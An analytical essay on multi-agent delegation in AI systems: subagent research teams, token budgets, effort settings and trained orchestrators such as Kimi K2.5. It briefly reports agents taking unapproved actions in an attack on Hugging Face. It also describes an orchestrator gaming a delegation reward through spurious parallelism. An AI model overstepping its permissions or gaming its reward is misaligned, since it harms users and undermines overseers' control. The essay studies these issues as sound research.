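The lead also has to write good instructions. At first it often gave subagents only a short phrase, such as a request to research the semiconductor shortage. Given that request, one subagent studied the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others both researched the supply chains of 2025. Anthropic found that a subagent needs an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Mistakes in the instructions were hard to correct because the lead waited for the whole batch to finish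 and could not redirect a subagent while it was working. The subagents also could not consult one another.

### A 90.2% gain on unequal budgets

A team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal set of research tasks. The gain is relative, so it could mean a rise from 20% to 38% or from 45% to 86%, and Anthropic doesn't report either system's score. Sonnet 4 is smaller and cheaper than Opus 4, so the gain did not come from using a stronger model for the subagents.

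Anthropic gives the example of a request to identify all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the work and found the answer, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. The question suits a team unusually well because each company's board can be looked up separately. Suppose there are 60 companies and each requires 5,000 tokens of reading. A single agent would have to read 300,000 tokens, more than its context can hold. If ten subagents took six companies each, each would read 30,000 tokens, and if each returned a list of 500 tokens, the lead would read only 5,000. The team would read just as much in total, but no agent would come close to filling its context.

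The comparison did not control for token use. In Anthropic's data, agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. If the evaluation was typical, the team used nearly 4 times as many tokens as the single agent. Under the matched-budget rule, beating a baseline that used fewer tokens cannot show that coordination helped. Two other baselines would have been more informative: one Opus 4 agent allowed to use as many tokens as the team, and several independent Opus 4 agents, each given the whole question, with a fixed rule for choosing among their answers.

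### What the tokens explain

Anthropic says multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". Its evidence comes from BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark that tests agents' ability to find obscure facts on the web. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance, and token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* attributes the 80% figure to internal testing but does not mention BrowseComp.

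The share of variance explained is

R² = 1 − (variance left after predicting performance from token use) / (total variance).

The 80% figure measures how closely performance follows token use in a particular set of results, and it depends on how much token use varies within that set. If differences in token use contribute 16 units of variance in performance and everything else contributes 4, token use explains 16/20, or 80%. In a set of runs where token use was only half as spread out, it would contribute 4 units and explain 4/8, or 50%, even though each extra token helped just as much. So the 80% does not carry over to another benchmark, or even to another selection of runs on BrowseComp.

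The correlation also does not separate the benefit of thinking for longer from the benefit of finding more, since a run that uses more tokens on BrowseComp has probably read more pages. It may include the benefit of dividing the work as well. The number of agents is not among Anthropic's three factors, but teams use more tokens than single agents. If the analysis included both teams and single agents, gains from dividing the work could be misattributed to token use.

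Anthropic's statement has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, extra tokens improve performance equally well however they are used, so fan-out is just another method of adding inference-time compute. On the weak reading, fan-out lets a system use tokens that a single agent could not. The rest of the post fits the weak reading better. Anthropic says separate context windows add capacity for parallel reasoning, and it recommends the design for tasks that exceed the limits of a single agent. In the board-member example, a larger token allowance would not have helped the single agent much if its context was already full.

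Other results count against the strong reading. Anthropic found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 raised performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did. According to OpenAI's *The builder's guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, with the standard software around it. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning from earlier turns and compressed long conversations, the score rose to 38.3%, while the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

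That result makes it more plausible that the contents of a context matter more than the number of tokens a system generates. It also weakens the case for subagents, because OpenAI attributes the gain to retained reasoning and compression, both of which a single run can use. Separate contexts may well have made the extra tokens usable in Anthropic's system, but Anthropic did not test whether a single agent with better memory would have done as well.

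### Tools that read and tools that change things

The research subagents have tools, which the workers in closed question answering lacked. Tool access is one of the features that might make delegation more agentic, but tools differ greatly in what they let a subagent do. Some only read information, such as web search or opening a document, while others change things by editing files, sending messages or running commands on a server.

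Reading tools can supply information that no amount of resampling can. Write Y for the correct answer, C for a closed prompt and S₁ to Sₙ for n samples from a fixed model. The samples depend only on the prompt, the model and chance, so

I(Y; S₁, …, Sₙ | C) = 0.

A search result R comes from outside the model, so I(Y; R | C) can be greater than zero. For example, one search may find a company's current list of directors, which even a thousand samples will not reliably produce if the list is not in the prompt and the model never learned it.

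However, a single agent can use the same search tool to retrieve the same page. If we compared a team that searches with a model that answers only from memory, we would wrongly attribute the tool's gain to fan-out. In Anthropic's evaluation, the single agent could also search, so web access does not explain the 90.2% gain.

Running subagents in parallel lets a system make more calls at once. Three to five subagents, each using at least three tools in parallel, can run nine to fifteen or more searches at the same time. Anthropic reports that running both subagents and tool calls in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. A single agent can also make several calls in parallel, so part of that saving does not require subagents.

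The other change is that the lead sees less of each call. A short report saves space in the lead's context but hides how the subagent chose its sources. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early agents consistently chose pages written to rank well in search engines over academic papers and personal blogs that ranked lower. A lead that receives only a summary could easily miss this. One remedy in Anthropic's post is to have subagents save their full output as files and pass back references, so that details aren't lost when one agent summarizes another's work.

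Claude Code's newer research command, `/deep-research`, keeps even more out of the lead's context. It runs as a workflow, a JavaScript program that starts subagents and handles their results. According to Anthropic's documentation, intermediate results stay in the program's variables and Claude receives only the final report. Before Claude receives the report, other subagents cross-check the claims, and the workflow drops any claims that fail. Those checks may catch more errors than a lead skimming summaries would, but Claude no longer sees the individual findings unless it looks for them.

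When a subagent only reads, a mistake mostly wastes tokens or puts a wrong sentence in a report. Two subagents that read the same page duplicate each other's work, but two that edit the same file can overwrite each other's changes. Anthropic similarly notes in an appendix to its 2025 post that, unlike read-only research, an action that alters lasting data can change the conditions for every later step. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a guide for programmers, recommends a single agent when several would compete to change the same resource. The lead agent can ignore a subagent's bad summary, but doing so won't restore a file the subagent deleted. Agents can also use tools that make changes for actions nobody approved, as OpenAI's agents did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

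Search tools and writing tools are not completely separate, because a web search sends its query to an outside server. An agent that reads a private document and then searches the web for a phrase from it has disclosed that phrase, which matters for a product that searches both private files and the public web. Still, writing tools add far more agency than search does, both to a single agent and to a team.

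Delegation can even reduce the access each run has, as with Claude Code's read-only code reviewer. In OpenAI's multi-agent interface, however, every subagent has all the tools configured in the request. If any of those tools has write access, each subagent is another run that can make a damaging change.

### Fan-out as an effort setting

In 2026 both companies began to offer fan-out alongside the settings that control how much effort a model puts into a request. OpenAI's July launch announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), describes two settings that raise performance above the model's usual level. "Max" gives one agent more time to reason, check and revise. "Ultra", which OpenAI calls the "highest-capability setting", runs four agents in parallel by default. OpenAI says ultra uses more tokens to produce better results faster.

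The announcement gives scores for GPT-5.6 Sol with and without ultra on three benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.1 consists of command-line tasks, and SEC-Bench Pro tests whether the model can demonstrate security flaws in complex software. The last column shows the share of the failures without ultra that ultra removed.

| Benchmark | Sol | Sol with ultra | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 90.4% | 92.2% | 19% |
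| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.8% | 91.9% | 28% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 71.2% | 74.3% | 11% |

These gains of two to three points are much smaller than the one Anthropic reported in 2025. One reason may be that a single run can now hold more text. OpenAI's reference page for the model, *GPT-5.6 Sol*, lists a context of 1,050,000 tokens, more than five times the length at which Anthropic's lead agent lost text. But the comparison is only suggestive, because Anthropic used a different set of tasks and because a model that already scores 90% has little room to improve.

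OpenAI presents ultra mainly as a way to reach higher scores sooner by using more agents. Its latency estimate is based on the root agent, which starts the others, while its token and cost totals include all the agents. Four agents working at once look efficient in minutes but much less so in tokens. The table also does not show what score one agent would have achieved with the tokens of four.

OpenAI gives programmers separate controls for reasoning effort and subagents, a setup mostly hidden from someone who chooses ultra from a menu. The reasoning effort setting for GPT-5.6 Sol runs from "none" through "low", "medium", "high" and "xhigh" to "max", and doesn't include ultra. Programmers turn on subagents with a separate field in the request, which OpenAI also uses for GPT-6 Astra. By default, up to four agents can be active at once, the root and three subagents. Subagents can start other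 subagents, and OpenAI sets no fixed limit on the total number or on how many layers they form. The agents can also message, interrupt and assign more work to one another.

Anthropic's version is Ultracode, a Claude Code setting released alongside workflows in the last week of May (Anthropic, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, selecting Ultracode in the effort menu set the effort level to "xhigh" and let Claude decide when to use a workflow. A workflow can run tens to hundreds of subagents in parallel.

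Anthropic has since separated the two. Its *Model configuration* page now describes Ultracode as "a Claude Code setting rather than a model effort level", and users can combine it with any level. Claude Fast's *Ultracode in Claude Code*, a third-party guide, dates the change to 28 September 2026. The switch is still in the effort menu, and Anthropic's table for choosing a level still lists Ultracode below "max", with a note that it is not a level. This is an improvement, because users can now ask for deeper reasoning without a team of agents, or for a team of agents that each reason only briefly.

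Whether splitting work among subagents gives a better answer depends on the task, though an effort scale suggests that a higher setting will do so if the user can afford it. OpenAI itself recommends one agent when each step depends on the one before, and in Kim and colleagues' Minecraft tasks, teams of agents did worse than a single agent while using more tokens.

The scale also leaves out what the additional runs can do. In Claude Code, a workflow's subagents follow the session's permission rules, so turning on Ultracode doesn't permit new kinds of commands, but it does increase the number of runs that can issue the permitted ones. Claude Code normally displays a warning when a workflow schedules more than 25 agents or its projected total passes 1.5 million tokens. The warning doesn't stop the run, but it alerts the user that one request has become a large group of agents. Ultracode turns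 this warning off because Anthropic treats the setting as consent to large runs.

Effort affects more than the amount of computation, however. Anthropic's documentation for programmers defines the setting as control over how many tokens Claude spends. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* says that effort also affects how many files Claude reads, how much it verifies and how far it proceeds before checking in with the user. In Anthropic's tests of two recent models, Claude made more choices on its own at higher effort levels, and Anthropic's account of the tests doesn't mention subagents. A single agent at maximum effort with permission to change files may therefore act more independently than a hundred subagents that can only search the web.

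## Models trained to decide when to split their work

Anthropic put rules about the number of subagents into its lead agent's prompt because early versions started too many. Researchers have also used models' own successes and failures to train them to decide when splitting their work is worthwhile. In the simplest of these systems, the model's copies can only write text, so researchers can study how a model chooses to divide its work without any tools or outside effects.

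### Spawning inside a chain of thought

In *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to divide its own reasoning. They used Countdown, which is similar to the Game of 24 except that the target varies from problem to problem. For the numbers 22, 26, 31 and 53 and the target 27, one solution is (53 − 31) / 22 + 26.

At any point while reasoning, the model can write a `spawn` command with a list of messages. The software then starts a child thread for each message and runs the children in parallel. Each child is the same model with only that message in its context. In the example, the parent might send one child the partial result 53 − 31 = 22, with 22, 22 and 26 left to use, and another child the partial result 26 + 31 = 57. A child stops by writing `join` and the text to return. In Countdown, it returns a solution if it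 found one and nothing otherwise, so its failed attempts never enter the parent's context. The parent waits for all the children, then continues from its earlier reasoning plus whatever they returned.

The model first learned to imitate searches that used both commands, which a conventional search program had produced for 500,000 example problems. Pan and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the choices that led to high rewards become more likely. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct, with no bonus for spawning. For comparison, they trained a second model of the same size (228 million parameters, tiny by current standards) to write its whole search as one text. Both models had a context of 4,096 tokens.

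With the same context limit, the spawning model solved 83.4% of the problems after reinforcement learning, and the serial model solved 60.0%. But the limit applied to each thread separately, so the spawning model had much more total context across its child threads. This supports the weak reading of Anthropic's claim about tokens, which is that dividing the work lets a model use more of them.

The spawning model still did better at equal total tokens, which is a harder test for it. Before reinforcement learning, it solved 80.1% of problems with about 20,000 tokens, while a majority vote over seven serial searches solved 66.6%. Best-of-n is a better baseline here, because a program can check a Countdown answer by doing the arithmetic. Eight serial searches, using about 24,000 tokens, contained a correct answer for only 68.4% of the problems. Independent searches often repeat each other's work,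 whereas a parent can send each child to a different part of the search. Below about 4,000 tokens, the spawning model did worse than the serial one, probably because managing threads also uses tokens.

By the PACE accounting, the remaining 11.7 points are an upper limit on the coordination effect. A single serial search of 20,000 tokens might have closed some of the gap, but it would not fit in the small context. The spawning model's training examples could also cover larger searches than the other model's, because no single text had to contain a whole search. Some of the advantage may therefore come from better training material.

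At equal latency, about five seconds per problem, the spawning model scored 75.2% and the serial model scored 57.3%. But Pan and colleagues ran this test on a server with eight graphics processors, reserving one for the main thread and leaving the others to the child threads, so the spawning model used more hardware to finish in the same time.

Their most useful experiment for this question tested what the model learned from reinforcement learning. Training raised accuracy from 75.5% to 83.4%, but it also raised the average number of children from 6.1 to 8.2 and total tokens by 52.5%. The model could have learned to divide problems better, or only to use more computation. To find out which, Pan and colleagues fixed the number of children at ten, the maximum. Accuracy was then 83.2% before reinforcement learning and 83.3% after. So the model had learned to spawn more children, and a rule of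 always starting ten would have done just as well.

This is strong evidence for the compute view, but it comes from a narrow test. Four-number Countdown problems are small enough for an ordinary program to try every combination, and more search nearly always helps solve them. The reward did not favor using fewer tokens, so training did little to teach the model when one thread was enough.

### Models that call themselves on a long input

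Splitting is more obviously useful when the input doesn't fit in the model's context. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a method that stores such an input outside the context, as a variable in a Python session. The model starts with only the input's length, its beginning and instructions for accessing it. It then writes code to look at parts of the text. That code can also call a language model on any piece of the input, in a loop if necessary, and save the answers in other variables. When the code prints something, only a short excerpt enters the model's context.

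For example, a task might ask how many of several thousand questions in a file are about places. The model can write a loop that cuts the file into pieces, has a second model label the questions in each piece, and counts the labels in Python. A loop of a few lines can make thousands of requests, whereas an orchestrator that starts subagents through ordinary tool calls has to write out each request, so its output limit restricts how many it can make. Claude Code's workflows also use code to start subagents.

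Zhang and colleagues varied the recursion depth. At depth 0, the model has the Python session but can't call other models. At depth 1, it can call ordinary models, and at greater depths it can call models that have their own Python sessions and can make further calls. In the table, GPT-5 is the main model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini answers its calls. Scores are out of 100.

| Task | Input length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 |
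|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 6–11 million | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| OOLONG | 131,000 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 32,000 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

BrowseComp-Plus questions require a few facts from a collection of 1,000 documents, far more than GPT-5 can read at once. Searching the collection with code produces nearly all the gain, and delegating to other models adds at most four points. In OOLONG, the model must label almost every line of the input and count the labels. Code alone lowers the score, and delegation accounts for the whole improvement, because a program can't reliably judge what a sentence is about by matching keywords. OOLONG-Pairs requires comparisons between pairs of entries, and both code and delegation help. OOLONG has only 50 questions and OOLONG-Pairs only 20, so differences of a few points on them mean little.

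On OOLONG-Pairs, an average run cost less with delegation, 39 cents at depth 3 compared with 69 cents at depth 0, though GPT-5 alone cost 16 cents. The gains came from giving each call a short, clean context, which a single run can't have if it must read the whole input. Parallel work didn't contribute, because the software in these experiments made the calls one after another.

Qwen3-Coder, by contrast, did worse when it was free to delegate. On questions about large code bases, it scored 66.0 at depth 0, then 56.0, 54.0 and 44.0 at depths 1 to 3. Zhang and colleagues attribute its poor results at greater depths to syntax errors. The model often wrote code that failed, and at greater depths so did the models it called.

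Results also depend on how well a model divides the work. On LongCoT-mini, a set of problems made of interdependent parts, GPT-5.2 alone solved 38.7% and the recursive version solved 50.6%. When Zhang and colleagues added hints on how to break the problems down, the recursive version's score rose to 65.6%. On the mathematics problems, the recursive version did far worse than GPT-5.2 alone without hints (5.6% against 26.0%) but slightly better with them (32.0%). The model's own divisions were therefore well short of the best available, and people could improve them with a few lines of advice.

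GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder did all this from a prompt. Zhang and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 example runs from Qwen3-Coder on unrelated tasks. This improved its performance as a recursive model by a median of 28% across the four tasks. They focused the training on the root model, which writes the code and starts the calls, because answering a call is much like ordinary reasoning.

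*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes recursive generation mathematically as one sequence of tokens divided into a stack of frames, with one frame for each unfinished subproblem. At every step, the model reads only the top frame. Starting a new subproblem adds a frame to the top of the stack, and finishing it removes that frame and leaves the answer in the frame below. Delegation looks very unlike teamwork in this description, because a subagent is a rule about which part of the text the model reads next. A longer chain of thought is the case in which the stack never has more than one frame.

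### Kimi K2.5

Kimi K2.5 makes the same kind of choice with subagents that can use the web. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the model in early 2026 with a mode called Agent Swarm. According to Kimi's announcement, the model can direct up to 100 subagents through up to 1,500 tool calls, with no roles or workflow defined in advance. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes how the model was trained to do this.

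The orchestrator delegates with two tools. One creates a type of subagent from a name and a system prompt that the orchestrator writes, and the other assigns a task to a subagent of that type. The subagents can search and browse the web, and each returns a single message when it finishes.

Moonshot trained only the orchestrator. The subagents were fixed earlier versions of the model, and training treated their reports as outside information, like search results. This avoids a credit assignment problem. If a team of 20 subagents gives a wrong answer, 19 of them may have done good work, and penalizing them all would discourage good work along with bad. Similarly, several subagents may have failed even when the team's answer is correct. Pan and colleagues trained parent and child agents together, but the children did short pieces of arithmetic.

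The reward for an answer *y* to a task *x* has three parts:

r(x, y) = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf(x, y).

The r_parallel term rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, r_finish rewards it for subtasks that the subagents complete, and r_perf measures how good the answer is. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero during training.

Moonshot added r_parallel to prevent what it calls serial collapse, where the orchestrator stops delegating and does everything alone. Suppose that early in training the orchestrator solves 50% of its tasks alone but only 45% with subagents, because it hasn't yet learned to write good instructions. If only correct answers earned a reward, training would favor working alone, and the orchestrator would soon stop practicing delegation. If starting subagents earned a bonus of 0.1, delegation would score 0.55 against 0.50, and the orchestrator would keep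 practicing. By the time the bonus disappeared, delegation might succeed 60% of the time, so training would favor it without the bonus.

The orchestrator could exploit the bonus by starting many subagents with nothing useful to do, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. r_finish is meant to prevent this by rewarding completed subtasks, but it only partly helps because trivial subtasks are easy to complete. Reducing both weights to zero is the stronger safeguard, because at the end of training the orchestrator gets no direct reward for the number of subagents or finished subtasks.

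Training also favored delegation in a way that doesn't involve the reward. Moonshot limited each attempt by its critical steps, which it defines as

CriticalSteps = Σₜ [S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t)].

An attempt consists of stages t. In each one, the main agent takes S_main(t) steps, usually one, and may start a group of subagents, of which the i-th takes S_sub,i(t) steps. The stage's critical steps are the main agent's steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If the main agent uses one step to start three subagents that take 10, 20 and 30 steps, the stage has 31 critical steps, though the system has taken 61 steps in total. Dividing the same work evenly, at 20 steps each, would lower the number of critical steps to 21. If a single agent did the work, all 60 steps would count.

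This encourages balanced divisions. An extra subagent that doesn't shorten the longest branch brings no benefit, but it also brings no penalty as long as it finishes before the slowest one. Moonshot chose the training tasks accordingly, including broad searches, long documents and mass file downloads that a single agent could hardly complete within its limits. The prompts contained no instruction to work in parallel, but the tasks and the limit made it hard to succeed any other way.

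Moonshot reports these scores for the finished model:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own swarm benchmark | 41.6 | 58.3 |

Moonshot designed the tasks in the third benchmark to reward parallel work, so the large gain there is unsurprising. On BrowseComp, the swarm beat the plain single agent by almost 18 points, but most of that gain came from overcoming the context limit. In the same report, a single agent that simply discarded its history each time its context grew too long scored 74.9, only 3.5 points below the swarm.

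Budgets were not equal either. On BrowseComp the orchestrator could take 15 steps and each subagent could take 100, so ten subagents could take 1,000 steps in total. Moonshot notes that the swarm also beat the history-discarding agent with fewer critical steps, but that measure leaves out most of the work that subagents do in parallel. The swarm's speed advantage is clearer. On WideSearch, where the task is to collect many separate items, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as one agent, and the advantage grew with the target score.

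K2.5 also chose less of the structure itself than the announcement suggests. In Moonshot's showcase example, a user asks K2.5 to turn 24 hours of video game recordings into a web page. The model starts 32 subagents, one for each video, and later nine more to cut clips. In its reasoning, it justifies the first 32 by citing a file of standing instructions that recommends parallel subagents for any video larger than 25 megabytes. K2.5 still decides what each subagent should look for and where to save its results.

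Kimi K2.6, the next version, raises the limits to 300 parallel subagents and 4,000 steps, and its coordinator can reassign work when a subagent fails or stalls. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how K2.6's training data or methods differ from K2.5's, so outsiders can't tell whether Moonshot used a new reward to train K2.6 to manage more subagents or mainly raised the limits.

### A structure that fits the task and adds nothing

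The Kimi results don't separate the effect of choosing a good structure from the effect of the extra work that a larger team does. *MAS-Orchestra* (Ke, Ming and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It trains an orchestrator to plan the whole team at once, including which subagents to create and how information flows between them. A program then runs the plan, and the orchestrator never reads the partial results. In training, the orchestrator receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, with nothing extra for delegating.

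To vary the task's structure, they generated arithmetic word problems from diagrams of subtasks, in which an arrow means that one subtask needs another's answer. Some problems had long chains of dependent steps, some had independent parts, and some had steps that combined many earlier results. Another set contained false intermediate answers, each with advice to verify it. The orchestrator, a small model called Qwen-2.5-7B, decided how many subagents to use.

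When the subagents were also Qwen-2.5-7B, teams beat a single agent on most kinds of problem, except long chains of dependent steps, which leave nothing to do in parallel. When the subagents were the much stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the advantage disappeared on every kind of problem except those with false answers. One strong agent did as well as a team even on problems with fully independent parts, which seem ideal for a team.

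Ke and colleagues say the designs their orchestrator learned match the structure of the task. On BrowseComp-Plus, for example, it typically ran three or four searches in parallel and added an agent to combine the results, a sensible way to divide a research question. It scored 11.0%, compared with 8.6% for a single search agent. On the word problems, though, a sensible division didn't help once one agent could reliably solve the whole problem. An orchestrator can therefore understand how a task divides, in the practical sense that its plan follows the divisions, even when the plan isn't worth carrying out.

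Coordination may explain only part of the teams' advantage on problems with false answers. Single agents scored close to zero, while teams often included an agent that checked the others' conflicting claims. But Ke and colleagues had trained the orchestrator on problems of this kind and had not trained the single agent, so some of the difference may come from the orchestrator learning not to trust the notes. A fairer comparison would give the single agent the same training, or even just a prompt that warned it about the notes.

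Something like serial collapse also occurred when the orchestrator began as a reasoning model, trained to solve problems by thinking at length. It tended to solve the problem itself and then hand it to one subagent, even if the subagent was better at such problems. Plans with a single subagent became the most common as training went on. When the orchestrator began as an ordinary instruction-following model, three subagents became the most common number, and the results were better. The reward was the same in both cases, so whether the model learned to delegate depended on its earlier training.

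### Choosing a computation as choosing an action

Whether choosing how to split its work makes a system more of an agent depends partly on what counts as an action. *ThreadWeaver* (2025), which develops the approach of Pan and colleagues, calls spawning and joining "control actions" that a model can take alongside writing text. This is the usual sense of "action" in reinforcement learning, which covers any output that training can reward, whether or not it affects the world.

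There is an older argument that the vocabulary is apt. Around 1990 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of metareasoning, or reasoning about what to reason about. A system with limited time can't consider everything before it acts, so it has to choose its computations, and Russell and Wefald proposed to judge them as one would judge any other action, by their expected consequences. Write a₀ for the action that the system would choose now and a_c for the one it would choose after a computation c. The value of the computation is

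V(c) = E[U(a_c) − U(a₀)] − cost(c),

where U is how good an action turns out to be and E is the average over what the computation might reveal. Suppose the best plan so far is worth 10, and a subagent has a 30% chance of finding one worth 16. Starting it is worth 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 on average, so the system should do so if the cost is lower than 1.8. If no result could change the choice of plan, the subagent is worth nothing, however interesting its report.

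A model that delegates well behaves roughly as if it made this calculation. Training for correct answers with a limit on computation pushes a model toward this behavior, even if it never computes a value explicitly. Pan and colleagues' model had learned only to start more children, not yet to judge when they were worth starting.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues more broadly against trying to make AI safe by confining it to information and leaving every action to people. He says such "tool AIs" would be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than AIs that act for themselves, because "all problems are reinforcement-learning problems". A system that thinks efficiently has to decide what to look at, what to try next and when to stop. If it learns from the results of those decisions, it is already doing what an agent does, and a ban on outside actions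 only makes it worse at its job.

The argument suggests that efficient fan-out to subagents already involves agency, because someone has to decide how to divide the work and a fixed rule will be wasteful on many tasks. A model that learned to decide would be better and more agent-like, so developers would have a commercial reason to build it. Kimi K2.5 fits that prediction quite well, since Moonshot wanted faster results on large tasks and trained the model to choose how to divide them.

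One objection is that these choices affect only the system's own computation. When the Countdown model spawns a child, the only result is more text about arithmetic. However well it learns to spawn, it cannot send a message, change a file or get access to another computer. If agency means acting on the surroundings, the model has almost no agency, even though it chooses much of the structure of its own work.

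I find that reply convincing for Countdown, and metareasoning itself offers some support.

Russell and Wefald's theory also applies to a single model deciding whether to end its chain of thought, and to a chess program choosing which move to examine next. Few people would call the chess program an agent in the worrying sense. If choosing computations were enough for agency, longer reasoning would also count as agency, and spawning subagents would be no different.

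Gwern's argument is stronger as a prediction about where development leads. Developers can stop at many points between a system that allocates its own computation and one that acts without supervision, but the change needed to get from one to the other can be small. Kimi's orchestrator starts a subagent with much the same kind of command as the Countdown model, but its subagents can browse the web, and in the video example they also wrote files. With tools like these, a decision to delegate can have effects outside the system even if the model makes that decision in the same way.

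### What a reward for delegating changes

The reply depends on the assumption that the model delegates to get better answers. Pan and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, so their model spawned more because that helped it answer correctly. Moonshot's r_parallel rewarded delegation itself, at least early in training, which could in principle leave the model with a tendency to delegate whether or not it helps.

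Reducing the weight to zero removes the incentive, but training doesn't necessarily undo a habit it doesn't penalize. Suppose an orchestrator has learned to start ten subagents for a question that two could answer. If the answer is just as good and the slowest subagent takes no longer, r_perf and the number of critical steps stay the same, so training doesn't reward using fewer. Penalizing every step by every subagent would, but it could bring back serial collapse.

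Moonshot's training curves don't show whether the model learned to delegate even when it is useless. Parallelism rose gradually along with accuracy, as one would expect if delegation was helping. But the training tasks were designed to favor parallel work, so they provide little evidence about how the model handles tasks that don't benefit from it.

Such a habit would weaken the reply only indirectly. If the subagents only return text, the harm is a larger bill. If they have tools that change things, more runs would take outside actions than the task requires, for reasons unrelated to the user's request. The habit still wouldn't show that the orchestrator wants a larger team in any richer sense, since a reflex left over from training would produce the same behavior.

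A fairly simple experiment could detect the habit. K2.5's weights are public, so researchers could give it tasks that one agent can already solve, offer it the delegation tools without recommending them, and count the subagents it starts. They could then repeat the test with a stated price for each subagent to see whether it starts fewer.

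## Teams that share results while they work

Kimi K2.5's subagents report only to the orchestrator, and only when they finish, so one subagent's discovery can't help the others while they are still working. In two studies from the autumn of 2026, identical agents worked without an orchestrator and posted results in a shared place during the task. On most of the hard, automatically scored tasks, the teams outperformed the best of the same number of independent agents. Debate had mostly failed to beat independent answers on equal budgets, but debaters could only weigh one another's arguments, while these agents could run a teammate's idea and measure the result.

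### A shared log and no roles

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, started two to five copies of a model in the same workspace, with the same task and prompt. The agents post to shared files: a log of findings, a list of ideas that failed and a record of scores. At the start, each agent claims a numbered slot and declares an approach that no other agent has taken. Each agent is prompted to keep its approach until another clearly beats it on a measured result, and even then to keep one difference of its own. The agents can use another file, initially empty, to write their own rules for avoiding collisions.

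The main test was ARC-AGI-3, whose players must work out each game's rules and goal by playing it. Park and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solves almost none of the games alone, because newer models such as GPT-6 Astra leave little room for a team to do better. Each game has six to ten levels, and each agent can take up to five times as many actions on a level as the human baseline. Team members play separate copies of the game, so an agent that reads a solution in the log still has to carry it out. A team solves a game if any member clears every level.

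The table shows averages over 25 games, with 20 trials per game for each team size and 64 for single agents.

| Number of agents | Communicating team | Best of the same number working alone | Independent agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 13 |
| 5 | 8.0% | 2.2% | 33 |

By the end of the evaluation, the team of five had used about 24 million output tokens, nearly twice as many as five independent agents. The comparison with 2.2% therefore favors the team. The single-agent results allow a closer match, because Park and colleagues estimate the score of k independent agents on a game from the number of successes, s, among its 64 single runs:

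best@k = 1 − C(64 − s, k) / C(64, k).

The formula gives the chance that k randomly chosen runs include at least one success, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The published rates imply six successes on the game FT09, one each on AR25 and SB26, and none on the other 22 games. Ten agents would use roughly as many tokens as the team of five. With k = 10, the formula gives 65.6% on FT09 and 15.6% each on AR25 and SB26, or an average of 3.9% over all 25 games.

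The team's 8.0% is still about twice as high. A single agent solves 0.5%, so in the PACE accounting, compute accounts for at least 3.4 percentage points of the team's gain and coordination for at most 4.1.

The figure of 33 agents is uncertain because half of the pool's score comes from two games, AR25 and SB26, each solved by only one run. A pool of 33 runs has a 52% chance of including the run that solved AR25, and the same chance for SB26. About 21 agents would have matched the team if one more single agent had solved each game, and no pool could have matched it if none had solved either, because FT09 alone contributes at most 4%. The finding that the team did about twice as well with a similar number of tokens is more reliable.

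Two games, FT09 and LP85, account for 87% of the gap between 8.0% and 2.2%, and the team solved only two others even once. But it got further than the best of five on 18 of the 25 games, by an average of up to 4.3 levels, and it never fell behind by more than 0.85 of a level.

### The game that no single agent solved

The most striking result is on LP85, which the team of five solved in 13 of 20 trials and single agents in none of 64. Park and colleagues describe it as a task that no single agent can solve, but 64 failures don't establish that. If a single agent succeeds with probability p, the chance of 64 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁴, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 4.6%. At that rate, the best of five independent agents would succeed

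1 − (1 − 0.046)⁵ ≈ 21%

of the time. The team's rate was 65%, and even the bottom of its 95% confidence interval, about 41%, is nearly double that. Communication therefore made a large difference on this game. But single agents may solve it occasionally, and at 4.6% each, 23 of them would do as well as the team.

Park and colleagues tested whether a single agent with more time could match the team on LP85 and SB26. They gave it five times the usual number of actions, the same total as the team. On SB26, the single agent never finished the game, while the team finished it in 15% of trials and the best of five in about 8%. On LP85, its success rate was no higher than 10% on any level. This is oddly low, because the best of five cleared an early level 72% of the time, which requires each agent to clear it about 22% of the time with a fifth of the actions. Something other than a shortage of actions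 probably held the single agent back, perhaps a context full of old moves, so its long run is a weak baseline.

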